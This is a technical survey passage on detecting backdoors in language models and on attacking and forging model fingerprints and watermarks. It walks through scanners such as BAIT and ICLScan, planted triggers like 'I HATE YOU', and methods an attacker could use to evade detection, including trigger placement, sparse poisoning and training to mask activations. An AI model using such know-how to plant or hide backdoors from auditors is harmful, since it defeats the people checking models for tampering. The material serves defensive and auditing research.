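The scanner missed five backdoored models. In two Llama models, the trigger was not among the strings from step 2. In the other three, the trigger was on the list, but fragments of "I HATE YOU" pushed it out of the top ten. Those fragments also strongly affect the model, though they don't set off the backdoor. A person who read the candidates for these three models and saw "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU" would probably have investigated further.

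None of the 13 clean models gave a false alarm, although one came close with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". With only 13 models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%.

The scanner also flagged five of the six insecure-code models. In four of them, it recovered most or all of "Current year: 2024". In the fifth, its best candidate was a code fragment that looks like part of a database command. When given this fragment, the model wrote insecure programs on 80% of the tasks. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a sign of the backdoor, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write careless database code. Running it on a clean model would show whether it does.

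The evidence for the code test is also thinner because the clean-model results cover only the similarity test and 20 tasks is a small sample. Suppose a clean model writes insecure code 10% of the time and does so on 2 of the 20 tasks without a candidate. A candidate with no effect then has about a 4% chance of giving 5 or more insecure programs. If the results for the ten candidates were independent, the chance of at least one such false alarm would be about one in three.

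Khilar treats 36 out of 41 as the result that a weights-only method has to match.

### BAIT and ICLScan

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with two other recent methods. One of them, *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), reconstructs the attacker's target text instead of the trigger. Suppose a trigger makes a model write "Click", followed by a malicious link. During training, the model learns that each token of this target follows the one before it. Shen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a backdoored model given an ordinary prompt and the first token of the target will assign a high probability to the rest of the target, even without the trigger.

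BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of 20 ordinary prompts and checks whether the model always continues in the same way. After "Click", a clean model might write about national parks or a recipe, depending on the prompt, but a model backdoored to give a link keeps returning to that link. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3.4 × 10³¹ seven-token targets, but BAIT only has to find the first token because a backdoored model then generates the rest. Testing every first token on 20 prompts takes 640,000 runs. BAIT needs the model's output probabilities but not its weights.

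On 153 models, BAIT averaged 98% on a scale where 50% is guessing, while five other methods averaged 61%. It also came first in one round of the TrojAI competition. BAIT gives each model a Q-score based on the probabilities of the predicted tokens. In the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* tests, it flags any model that scores above 0.9.

The link between the tokens depends on how much of the training data the attacker poisons, so an attacker might try to evade this kind of search by poisoning less. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) tests that idea on CodeScan, a scanner that reconstructs targets in models that write code. CodeScan recovered the target with 0.2% to 5% of 80,000 training examples poisoned, even where the backdoor rarely worked. When the attacker used three targets, CodeScan missed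 one.

The other method, *ICLScan*, tries to plant a second backdoor. It puts a few examples in the prompt that pair a new trigger with the suspected behaviour, then measures how often the new trigger works. Models that already have a backdoor pick up the new one more easily. *ICLScan* reports near-perfect detection, but the auditor has to know which behaviour to test for.

On Microsoft's fixed-answer models, both methods did worse than their developers had reported:

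| Model family | Models | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | 6 | 83% | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often settled on another string with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings were suspicious. ICLScan did poorly even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". However, BAIT's rates correspond to 3 out of 7, 12 out of 13 and 10 out of 13, one more model than the table lists in each family, so they may include a model that the other two columns leave out. The gap between BAIT and the scanner on the two larger families is small enough for this to affect the comparison.

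### Partial triggers

Several of the scanner's successes involved strings other than the trigger, which Bullwinkel and colleagues call fuzzy triggers. To measure the effect, they randomly selected zero to five tokens from the five-token trigger, making 100 selections of each length, and tested them on new prompts.

In the smallest model, the 270-million-parameter Gemma, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor roughly half the time. Some of the Gemma models had learned to react to a vertical bar alone. If each bar is a separate token, two of the trigger's five tokens are bars, which would account for most of the single-token activations. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens, and two of them responded on every prompt to reconstructed strings that shared only the opening bar with the trigger. Phi-4-mini required a closer match. The researchers found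 no clear link between how close the match had to be and the model's size or fine-tuning method.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, from July 2026, extends this to other triggers. The researchers planted three backdoors in each of two models and tried ten alternative words for each trigger, all of them pieces of the original. This table gives the share of 50 harmful requests that the models answered with some of these pieces:

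| Text added to the request | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| BadMagic (planted) | 70% | 50% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |
| Discussing OpenAI (planted) | 66% | 38% |
| OpenAI | 64% | 44% |
| AI | 42% | 22% |
| Current year: 2024 (planted) | 66% | 58% |
| Current year: | 58% | 60% |
| 2024 | 54% | 32% |

The table would be easier to interpret if it had a row for requests with nothing added. Every piece scored at least 30% on Llama 2, even meaningless ones such as "gic" and "Cur", so those models may have answered nearly a third of harmful requests anyway. The Qwen results are more convincing because the model was not just answering everything. "Current year:" worked as well as the whole phrase, but "Current yea" worked on only 20% of requests.

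Fuzzy triggers shorten an auditor's search, much as alternative triggers do for image classifiers. If a model responds to a single vertical bar, the token look-up by Hughes and colleagues would probably be enough. Khilar suggests that fine-tuning a model to respond to one trigger may generally make close variants work too, in which case searching for the exact original string is the wrong goal. A trigger protected by a cryptographic hash would be an exception.

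### How an attacker could avoid the scanner

The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that is available only through a web service. Microsoft adds that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and may miss triggers planted as fingerprints.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that attackers could train a model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger, not to close variants. In their fixed-answer tests, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models, and in 30 of those its best candidate contained the whole trigger, so this training would have put at most six detections at risk. Extra training could also change what the model memorises, though, which they did not test.

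Attackers have simpler ways to make a trigger harder to extract. One is to put it at the end of the prompt. In these experiments, the trigger comes first in every poisoned prompt, right where the leaked text begins. If it came last, the model would have to write out a whole poisoned message before reaching it. Poisoning less of the data could also help, because step 2 uses only the largest group of similar outputs. If 1% of the outputs contained the trigger, that would be about five out of 510, and the largest group would probably consist of something else.

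Bullwinkel and colleagues also warn about triggers that vary or depend on context. The scanner finds recurring strings, and when the trigger is a writing style or a topic, the poisoned examples may have no string in common.

### A backdoor that barely leaked

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026), Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for leakage from a backdoor of this sort. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer with a quotation from Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, whenever the user expresses obsessive love for the series. About 5% of the training examples had the trigger. Another 5% were near misses, such as prompts that mention Harry Potter without the obsession, which the model learned to answer normally. The rest were ordinary instructions.

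With no prompt, the model wrote 512 short texts. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire". About 50 would have been related to it if the texts had reflected the training data. This suggests that the first step of Microsoft's scanner would have produced little text related to the backdoor, although this test did not run the scanner itself, which uses many decoding settings and starts from the marker for the user's turn.

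Their own method, activation-matched finetuning, does not depend on memorised data. It compares the suspect model with a clean public model, called the anchor, and works as follows:

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts and record the suspect's activations on them, which are the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer.
2. Fine-tune the anchor until its activations on those prompts match the suspect's as closely as possible.
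3. Run both models on a large and varied set of new prompts and measure how much their activations still differ.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. Where the two models still disagree, the suspect is probably doing something unusual. For a prompt x, one version of the score is

s(x) = Σ (1 − cos(h_anchor(x), h_suspect(x))),

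summed over the layers. Here h is a model's activation at the end of the prompt, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two activations, which is 1 when they point the same way.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, each on one theme, and compared each group's average with the rest. The Harry Potter group scored about 6 standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional series scored about 3 above, though neither group meets the backdoor's condition. Prompts that did meet it scored about 200 standard deviations above, but an auditor who already had those prompts would not need the method. When the researchers scored the 512 leaked texts, the "Goblet of Fire" question ranked second. Leaking could therefore supply candidates, and scoring could pick out the suspicious ones.

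The auditor finds groups related to the trigger rather than the exact trigger, but this can still help. For example, one backdoor gives a left-leaning answer only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks about policy. Groups related to each condition scored about 3 standard deviations above average, although neither condition alone reliably set off the backdoor. An auditor could have guessed the combination from those groups.

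Both research teams tested the same public Llama 2 model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger. Microsoft's scanner recovered the trigger. Activation matching ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them made the model write "I HATE YOU".

The result also depends on which themes are in the set. Claude, Anthropic's language model, generated the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers because they would expect any large collection of prompts to contain some. They acknowledge that a large general collection would be a better test. Each audit requires fine-tuning a whole model, and all the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters.

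Haselhorst and colleagues then tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the model with a penalty for activations that differed from the anchor's. The mildest penalty cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 43% and 48%. The Harry Potter group fell from first place to 9th or 31st out of 518, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. With the strongest penalty, the group fell as far as 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor. But some attackers might accept a backdoor that works almost half the time, and an auditor who reads only the top ten groups would miss a group ranked 31st.

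An arbitrary trigger string has no related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues tested two of the models from the 2024 competition in which entrants recovered "ILoveAppleJuice". The highest-scoring groups were requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats. This is good evidence that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it doesn't help an auditor find the strings that bypass them.

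## Finding ownership fingerprints in language models

The prompts in an ownership fingerprint are usually arbitrary strings, so a thief can't find them by searching related topics, and there is no bad behaviour to look for. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses ten jumbled prompts that all produce the Japanese word for hedgehog. The case for the method's security is that any sequence of tokens could be a prompt, so guessing one looks hopeless.

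### How hard the prompts are to guess

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000^10 sequences of ten tokens, or about 2^150. These publishers chose their triggers well, unlike many others. Their published code picks 8 to 15 strings at random from a list of about thirty, joins them, and shuffles all the characters. Having the list doesn't help a thief much, because the nearly 80 characters in one example prompt can be arranged in more than 2^300 ways.

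But a thief needs only a prompt that works, not the exact one. The researchers generated new prompts with the same recipe and tried them on twelve fingerprinted models that had gone through further fine-tuning. Eight of the models never gave the secret answer, and two gave it 0.9% of the time. The other two, versions of Llama 2 fine-tuned on a set of instructions called Dolly, gave it for 19.6% and 35.7% of the new prompts. At the higher rate, someone with the published code would need about three tries. The researchers still consider guessing unlikely to succeed because the prompts are random. They are right about guessing the exact prompts, but not about finding a prompt that works on these two models.

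The thief would also recognise a prompt that triggers the fingerprint, because the scheme keeps only the prompts private and makes the answer public. A thief who knows the answer doesn't even need the prompts, since blocking that one Japanese word is enough to hide the fingerprint and few customers will notice.

Another version of the method is much harder to search. The publisher trains a small add-on network, the adapter, together with the model's embeddings, and releases the model without the adapter. Without the adapter, even the correct prompts have no effect, so trying prompts on the released model cannot reveal them. As with the dormant image watermark, this makes verification harder for the owner, who needs the suspect model's embeddings.

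### Searching for the answer instead

A publisher could also keep the answer secret. To test whether a fingerprinted model would reveal it, the researchers had four models write 2,000 texts each, given only the start-of-text marker. Only one of the 8,000 texts contained the answer, the word for hedgehog, and the researchers concluded that there was no noticeable leak.

Hoscilowicz, Popiolek and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Carriers of Hidden Messages*, found the answer anyway. They reasoned that a fingerprinted model rarely begins a text with the first token of the answer, but that once this token is in place, the rest is very likely to follow. Sampling a few thousand texts covers only the openings that the model is fairly likely to choose. Their method, unconditional token forcing, tries every opening once:

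1. Give the model the marker that opens a text, followed by a single token from the vocabulary. Leave out the chat markers that normally surround a user's message.
2. Let the model continue for a few tokens, always taking the most likely one, and record the average probability of the tokens it chose.
3. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary.
4. Take the tokens with the highest averages and let the model continue from each for 50 tokens.
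5. Look for continuations that repeat the same phrase over and over.

For a vocabulary of 32,000, steps 1 to 3 need 32,000 short runs, while trying every ten-token prompt would take 2^150. The loop took 1.5 hours on one A100 GPU, and processing several inputs at once would make it faster. BAIT, the scanner that reconstructs an attacker's target text, saves work in the same way.

### What the loop recovered

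The main test used a fingerprinted Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Most of the high-probability continuations came from the model's original training data, such as the opening of a JavaScript function. Three tokens each led to a different repeated word, the Japanese for "hedgehog", the Russian for "spacious" and the Thai for "articles". Only the hedgehog output contained just the repeated word and punctuation.

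Hoscilowicz and colleagues then ran the loop on the other five fingerprinted models that the publishers had released. All six models produced the secret answer with high probability, but only two repeated it endlessly. The check in step 5 would have missed the answer in the other four, so a thief would have had to pick it out of a list of mostly code and stock phrases without knowing what to look for. A Japanese animal name might stand out in such a list, but an ordinary English word probably wouldn't.

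The loop never recovered a prompt. Hoscilowicz and colleagues tried starting from the first token of the prompt and from the chat markers, and they looked at the ten most likely continuations, but found no hint of the prompt. They suggest that training raises the probability of the answer and has little effect on the probability of the prompt. This fits the recommended form of Instructional Fingerprinting, which trains the model to produce the answer but not to write out the prompt. The publishers chose this form because learning the random prompts seemed to make the model worse at ordinary tasks. This choice also seems to have kept the prompts from leaking.

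A thief may need only the answer to remove the fingerprint. In *Unconditional Token Forcing*, an earlier paper on the method, Hościłowicz, Popiołek and colleagues point out that a thief with three candidate answers can train the model not to give any of them. All ten prompts share one answer, so this would disable the whole fingerprint.

The attack requires control over the raw input. When the researchers kept the chat markers and put the first token of the answer after them, the model wrote the answer once and then produced unrelated text. When they typed the token into an ordinary chat window, they got nothing useful. This protects the fingerprint from customers who only have a chat window, but not from a thief who has the weights and can control the raw input.

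### Hiding the answer from the loop

The loop misses some answers even when they have no special protection. If the hidden text is "This is a hidden message for you", a model that starts with "This" and always picks the most likely next token may write "This is a great journey!" instead, because that sentence is much more common.

Hoscilowicz and colleagues propose a defence that creates this effect on purpose. In their example, the secret question is "Who is the president of the USA?" and the hidden answer is "Zurek steganography uses LLMs". Żurek is a Polish soup, so they also train the model to continue the word "Zurek" on its own with "is the best soup". Someone who forces the first token then gets the sentence about soup instead of the hidden answer.

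A searcher who samples less likely continuations might still find the answer, so a stronger version lowers the probability of each of its tokens when the secret question is absent. The training loss is

L = L_CE + α Σ p(hₜ | h₁ … hₜ₋₁)²,

where L_CE is the usual loss for giving the right answer to the secret question, hₜ is the t-th token of the answer, and α sets the strength of the penalty. This can overshoot. A sensible word with a probability close to zero is suspicious too, and a searcher could look for exactly that. In the final version, training therefore continues until none of the protected tokens is among the 100 most likely or the 100 least likely at its position.

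This took 14 passes through the training data for a short answer and 16 for a 40-word answer. The researchers protected only the first five tokens of the long answer. The small model TinyLlama's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell modestly, from 60.5% before the hidden text was added to 52.6% with the text alone and 55.1% with the text and the defence.

No known extraction method recovered the hidden text, but nobody designed those methods with this defence in mind. A blind search for five protected tokens would cover about 2^75 sequences. However, training stops lowering a token's rank once it leaves the top 100, so many tokens may end up not far below that cutoff. If they all lie within the next 200 places, a searcher could try every first token and only those 200 candidates at each of the next four positions. That would leave about 2^46 sequences, which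 is still a large search.

### Rare tokens and random strings

A single rare token is a poor choice for a secret prompt. Ordinary users never type it, but a thief could find it by testing the whole vocabulary. It also may not survive further fine-tuning. Instructional Fingerprinting planted "cf" as a trigger in eleven models, and fine-tuning them again erased it completely in ten.

A method by Cai and colleagues builds the secret from several under-trained tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rarely appeared in the training text. *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this affects the model's performance less. But it also shortens the search, because a thief with the weights can list the likely under-trained tokens by looking for embeddings that training barely changed. If there are 300 of them, there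 are about 2^82 possible ten-token prompts instead of 2^150. If the answer also consists of such tokens, the forcing loop needs 300 runs instead of 32,000.

Random strings have a different weakness, which is that the thief can wait for the owner to send them. To prove the theft through the thief's website, the owner has to type in the secret prompt. Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, tested a filter that refuses such prompts. It uses a small language model to calculate the log-perplexity of each incoming prompt,

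−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability that the small model gives to each token after the ones before it. Unusual text scores high. The researchers set the threshold with real conversations between people and chatbots, so that the filter turned away few genuine customers.

One of the fingerprints Nasery and colleagues attacked was MergePrint, whose prompts come from GCG, a gradient search that tends to produce gibberish. Their filter, which scores prompts with a language model, stopped all of the fingerprint prompts without making the fingerprinted model less useful. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was good enough to do the scoring. They list Instructional Fingerprinting as having the same weakness.

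An owner can't avoid the filter by choosing a random string more cleverly. If the filter uses the same vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, uniformly random tokens score at least ln 32,000, or about 10.4, on average, whichever model does the scoring, while ordinary text scores far lower. The filter measures the same unpredictability that makes each token hard to guess, so an owner who wants a prompt that is hard to guess and looks normal has to make it longer. If ordinary questions carry about 3 bits per token, a 16-token question has about 48 bits, and 128 bits would take 43 tokens.

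### Ordinary questions with odd answers

Some newer fingerprints use ordinary-looking questions that pass a perplexity filter. In Chain and Hash, for example, one question is about the function of a bougainvillea's thorny branch, and the secret answer is "Every". The thief can look at the answer instead of the question.

Nasery and colleagues found that fingerprinted models give far higher probabilities to their secret answers than to ordinary ones. A thief can therefore flag any answer with a probability above a threshold, such as 0.9, as a possible fingerprint. Training the fingerprint in more weakly would lower the probability but make later fine-tuning more likely to erase it. The answers stand out less when the owner inserts the fingerprint by editing selected weights directly. Suppressing one fingerprint of this kind, FPEdit, reduced the model's usefulness by about 10%, compared with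 about 5% for most of the others. Suppressing another, EditMF, which plants made-up facts about novels, barely reduced usefulness, because the secret answer kept appearing when the thief had the model try several different openings.

Fu and colleagues showed that other language models can also help to recognise a secret answer. They ran a fingerprinted model alongside two others and had each model score the others' answers by perplexity. The user received the answer that most models scored best. A fingerprint answer was usually rejected, because models that have not learned it give it a low probability.

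They also tested the trick of instructing the model to look for suspicious cues in the prompt. This table gives the share of ownership checks that failed under each method:

| Fingerprint | Looking for cues in the prompt | Comparing answers across models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 98% |
| Chain and Hash | 0% | 100% |
| Implicit fingerprints | 0% | 78% |

The word "FINGERPRINT" at the end of each prompt explains the 100% in the first row. Implicit fingerprints did best because their answers are sensible and fit the question, with the ownership information hidden in the choice of words. On one model, the comparison failed to detect half of them.

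A thief can also suppress a fingerprint without finding it, for instance by never letting the model use its likeliest first word.

An owner can avoid fixed answers by training the model to put a green-list watermark in its text whenever a question concerns a particular field, such as health. Nasery and colleagues searched for this watermark with an adapted form of token forcing, starting texts with a single common English word unrelated to health. Close to 35% of the results still carried a detectable watermark, compared with about 1% expected by chance. From these texts they worked out enough of the green lists to make 65% of ownership checks fail while keeping about 92% of the model's usefulness. This was the lowest failure rate among the ten schemes they attacked, so giving up fixed answers seems to help.

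### Thousands of fingerprints at once

In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, the researchers planted 24,576 fingerprints in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it noticeably worse. Earlier methods managed a few hundred at most, unless they used random strings. Owners need many fingerprints because each check shows the thief a prompt, which the thief can then block. The researchers assume that each fingerprint works only once, so an owner who uses ten per check could run more than 2,400 checks.

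Their prompts are English questions of 16 tokens, written by a language model at a low temperature, a setting that favours its likeliest words. They chose these because a thief can filter out random strings. The answers also have to be fairly natural. Pairing ordinary questions with random answers forces large changes on the model, and its performance dropped sharply after about 256 such pairs. The researchers therefore choose each answer as follows:

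1. Give the unmarked model the question and rank all possible next tokens by probability.
2. Skip the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability.
3. Choose one of the next three tokens at random.

They call this perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside the nucleus of a cell. The answers make sense but are uncommon, with an average probability of 1.4% before the fingerprint is added. With 1,024 fingerprints and the same safeguards for the model's performance, 77% of these answers survived fine-tuning, compared with 9% of random ones.

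Token forcing should be of little use against these fingerprints because each answer is a single token. Once a searcher supplies the first token, the model has nothing left to complete.

Planting many fingerprints leaks information about their answers, however. Thousands of one-token answers are bound to include repeats, and training on them makes the model use those words more often in general. Nasery and colleagues planted 4,096 of these fingerprints in a model, had it write many texts from an empty prompt, and compared its word counts with those of an unmarked model. Some of the secret answers appeared far more often in the marked model's texts. A thief could suppress these words without knowing any of the questions. The researchers therefore recommend making fingerprints independent of one another.

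More fingerprints also make it easier to find one by chance. A thief can use the same kind of language model to write questions and watch for answers with abnormally high probability. If the questions really have 48 bits, finding a single planted one takes about 1.4 × 10^14 tries on average. With 24,576 planted, finding the first takes about 10 billion, and the low temperature probably makes the true number smaller. But finding half of the fingerprints would still mean trying half of all the questions.

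### Comparing several copies

Some owners give copies of a model to several companies and put different fingerprints in each copy so they can trace a leak. Companies that work together can find these fingerprints by sending every question to all their copies. If one copy answers differently from the others, the question is probably a fingerprint. The companies don't need to run a search or know how the scheme works, but they do have to pay to run several copies at once.

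The remedy in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* is to assign fingerprints to copies at random, so that copies share some of them. In one test, the researchers created 2,048 copies and gave each copy each fingerprint with a probability of 24.3%. With 2,048 fingerprints, each copy has about 500, and any three copies share about 29 (2,048 × 0.243³). On those questions, the three copies give the same secret answer, so the companies see nothing unusual and pass it on.

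The owner then counts how many of the answers belong to each copy. Each of the three guilty copies matches at least 29 answers, while an innocent copy has only about 7 of the same 29 fingerprints. With more than 2,048 fingerprints in total, the owner identified at least one guilty copy almost every time, even against the best strategy the researchers could devise for the companies. The number of fingerprints needed rises steeply with the size of the group. In the researchers' worst-case guarantee, it grows in proportion to 2^K · K^(K+1) for K companies. But a group of K also pays K times as much to answer each question, so large groups would have little reason to steal the model.

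## Searching for a false proof of ownership

A forger who wants to claim someone else's model has an easier task than companies that compare their copies of a model to find the owner's real fingerprints, because any key that passes the ownership test will do. The difficulty depends on what share of all possible keys would pass and whether the forger can find one faster than by guessing.

Finding a false key that passes the test takes at most about as many tries as random guessing, which is about a million if one key in a million passes. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026), which deals with models that control robots, converts the pass rates for its own test into numbers of tries in this way. Its lowest pass rates, one in a million and one in a billion, come from a bell curve fitted to the scores of false keys.

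### Choosing a key to fit the model

A forger who can study the model before choosing a key rarely has to guess. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad et al., 2026) watermarks spiking neural networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The owner picks a secret input and 64 neurons, then trains the network so that each neuron stores one bit by ending up above or below its firing threshold. A suspect network must match at least 51 of the 64 bits. A random key has about a one-in-a-million chance of passing, and none of the 30,000 tested did.

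A claimant who can look inside the network does much better by choosing neurons and bit values that already match its state. Riaño and colleagues found that a key fitted this way can pass the test even though the claimant never watermarked the network.

*From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng et al., 2026) describes the same weakness in a fingerprint for language models. The owner asks the model 192 ordinary questions with two sensible answers each, and a secret seed determines which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. The resulting bits should match the owner's identifier, with some errors allowed. If the labels were random, an unrelated model's answers would match with a probability of about 2 in 10^33. But a claimant who chooses the labels after seeing the answers can make the bits match any identifier.

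With image classifiers, the forger can alter images to create false triggers. Adi and colleagues' watermark consists of 100 images with wrong labels, and a forger with the model's weights can make such images by following the gradient to adjust an ordinary picture until the model gives it the chosen label. Researchers call the result an adversarial example. *ROSE* (Kallas and Furon, 2022) estimates that this takes about 100 steps per image, each requiring as much computation as two runs of the model. Forty false triggers therefore take about 8,000 runs, or eight seconds at a thousand runs a second.

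### False claims prepared in advance

A time stamp on the evidence stops a forger who needs to see the model first. Liu and colleagues found a way around this, because an image that fools one classifier often fools others trained for the same task. Their forger works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on data similar to what other developers will use, plus between two and ten more to check that the images fool models in general.
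2. Adjust 100 images until all these classifiers get them wrong in the same way, changing no pixel value by more than 16 out of 255.
3. Seal and time-stamp the images and labels as the watermark of the first classifier.
4. Wait for someone else to release a classifier for the same task, then accuse them of theft.

Step 2 took 9 to 19 minutes on one graphics chip. Liu and colleagues then tested the claims on classifiers that nobody had stolen. For the scheme by Adi and colleagues on CIFAR-10, independent models matched 10% of an honest owner's triggers and stolen copies matched 48%, so a judge might set the threshold halfway, at 29%. An innocent model with a different architecture and different training data matched 94.3% of the forger's triggers. False claims beat the halfway threshold for all six schemes tested. False claims also worked against Amazon's commercial face-analysis service,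 with 68.4% matches against a threshold of 42.4%, although that task had only two possible labels. On CIFAR-10, a forger whose own classifier had 75% accuracy could claim a victim's classifier with 86.3% accuracy.

Owners who leave the model unmarked and identify copies by their natural behaviour face a similar attack. *FIT-Print* (Shao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) made images unusually easy, so that every competent classifier gives the same confident answer. Under one published comparison method, tested on dog photographs, this cut the measured distance between the forger's model and independent models from 0.131 to 0.093. Real copies averaged 0.108, so the independent models appeared closer to the forger's model than real copies did. Under a second method, the independent models moved closer but stayed further away than real copies. *FIT-Print* proposes testing for one particular pattern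 of outputs, fixed beforehand, and reports no false alarms with this test.

### ROSE: labels from a hash of all the triggers

ROSE is a watermark for image classifiers that prevents a forger from freely choosing the trigger labels. The owner selects s training images as triggers and picks a secret key. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the key assigns each trigger one of the c possible labels, and the owner trains the classifier on these pairs along with the normal data. In a dispute, the verifier receives the images and the key, regenerates the labels, and counts how many match the suspect model's predictions.

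With a random key, each label matches with probability 1/c, so the number of matches M follows a binomial distribution:

P(M ≥ m) = Σ C(s, j) (1/c)^j (1 − 1/c)^(s−j), summed over j from m to s,

where C(s, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of s. Kallas and Furon express this as a rarity in bits, R = −log₂ P(M ≥ m). Their smallest watermark has 40 triggers, and with ten classes a random key matches four of them on average. If 25 match, the probability is almost exactly 2^(−50), and the rarity is 50 bits. They use 50 bits as an example of an event too rare to be an accident. Their marked digit classifier matched 33 of the 40, which gives 86 bits.

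Even if a match is rare by chance, a forger can construct one deliberately. If the labels depend only on the key, the forger picks a key, reads off the labels and crafts 40 images to match, which takes 8,000 runs. Kallas and Furon therefore considered deriving each label from a hash of its own image, but this adds very little work. The forger crafts an image for some label, then changes the last bit of a random pixel until the hash gives that label too. With ten classes, this takes about ten hashes per image, or 400 in all, and such a tiny change rarely affects the classifier's answer.

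In the final design, the generator starts from a hash of all 40 images together. Changing one pixel in one image now changes all the labels, so the forger can't fix them one at a time. The forger still crafts 40 images with arbitrary labels, but then has to keep changing pixels until at least m labels match at once. The expected work is

W = s(2t·ω_F + 2^R·ω_H),

where t is the number of gradient steps per image, ω_F the cost of running the model once and ω_H the cost of hashing one image. For 40 triggers and 50 bits, this comes to the same 8,000 runs plus about 4.5 × 10^16 hashes.

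The formula somewhat overstates the work a forger must do. Common hash functions process their input in order, so a forger who changes only the end of the last image can reuse the rest of the calculation. That leaves about 2^50 short calculations, which take 13 days at a billion a second. Fifty bits is enough to rule out an accident but might not stop a determined forger. At 86 bits, the same search would take over two billion years.

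However, the forger only has to reach the verifier's threshold, not the owner's score. Kallas and Furon assumed a threshold of 20 bits, or 16 matches out of 40, when they tested how well the watermark survives the deletion of weights. A forger could reach that with about 42 million image hashes, which an ordinary computer can calculate in a few minutes. Such a low threshold seems unnecessary. Every marked classifier still scored at least 86 bits after fine-tuning, reducing the precision of the weights, or compressing the input images. Only heavy deletion of weights lowered the score to 20 bits, and it also ruined the classifier. A verifier could require 80 bits with little harm to honest owners.

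A thief can still follow the rules exactly by choosing new triggers and training them into the stolen model, and then both the owner and the thief pass the test. Kallas and Furon leave this attack to future work. The hash can't settle the dispute because it doesn't show whose triggers came first.

### ChainMarks: triggers from a one-way chain

Choi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ChainMarks*, also take away the choice of images. The owner picks a secret seed K and applies a hash function F repeatedly:

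B_L = F(K), then B_(L−1) = F(B_L), and so on down to B_1.

Each block B is a trigger image that looks like random noise. The labels are the digits of the owner's digital signature, written as a number with one digit per trigger (in decimal if there are ten classes). Each image has to be the hash of the next, so a forger who adjusts the images to get the right labels breaks the chain. No gradient passes through a hash function, so the forger can only try one seed after another. The chain also lets the owner reveal the first 20 images in one dispute and save the rest for later, because nobody can work out the remaining images by running the hash backwards.

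The verifier needs to know how many matches a random seed would produce. Classifiers do not spread noise evenly over their classes. When Choi and colleagues fed random images to a CIFAR-10 classifier, 99.6% of them went to one class, and five of the ten classes never came up. Their estimate therefore has two stages:

1. Run 10 million random images through the classifier and record the share that each class receives.
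2. For the classes that received none, keep generating images until one of them comes up, and repeat this 50 times to get an average. In a classifier with 100 classes, 49 had received none, and the first hit took another 11.5 million images on average. The 49 classes together therefore have a probability of about 1 in 11.5 million.

From these shares they calculate the probability of each number of matches. For CIFAR-10 and a chain of 100 triggers, a random seed produces at least 12 matches 0.15% of the time, at least 13 about 4 times in 10 million, and at least 14 about twice in a trillion. They set the threshold at 14 matches out of 100 to keep the chance of a lucky guess below one in 10 million.

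That threshold is unsafe if the forger can influence the labels. The model assigns nearly all noise to one class, so the number of matches is roughly the number of times that class's digit appears in the signature, whatever the seed. The calculation assumes that the digit appears 10 times in 100, but about one random string in eight contains it 14 times or more. Choi and colleagues mention a hash of the owner's name as a possible signature, so a forger might need to try only a few company names. A verifier can fix this by calculating the threshold from the claimant's own digits.

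The tests compared ChainMarks with four earlier schemes, including the one by Adi and colleagues. Optimised fake triggers defeated all four on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but failed against ChainMarks because they do not form a chain. All but one of 16 ways to remove the watermark also failed. The exception was transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a model trained in another domain and teaches it to imitate the stolen one. Adding the watermark lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on both datasets. After the attacks, an average of 67% of the labels still matched on CIFAR-10 and 34% on CIFAR-100.

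In the removal tests, a watermark counted as present if a random key had less than a 1% chance of doing as well. A forger would need to try about 100 seeds to pass that threshold, and testing each one takes only 100 runs of the model. After the 15 failed attacks, the chance of a random key doing as well ranged from 1 in 100 million to 6 in 1,000. A forger could match the weakest of these proofs of ownership by trying a couple of hundred seeds.

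### Chain and Hash: answers from a hash of all the questions

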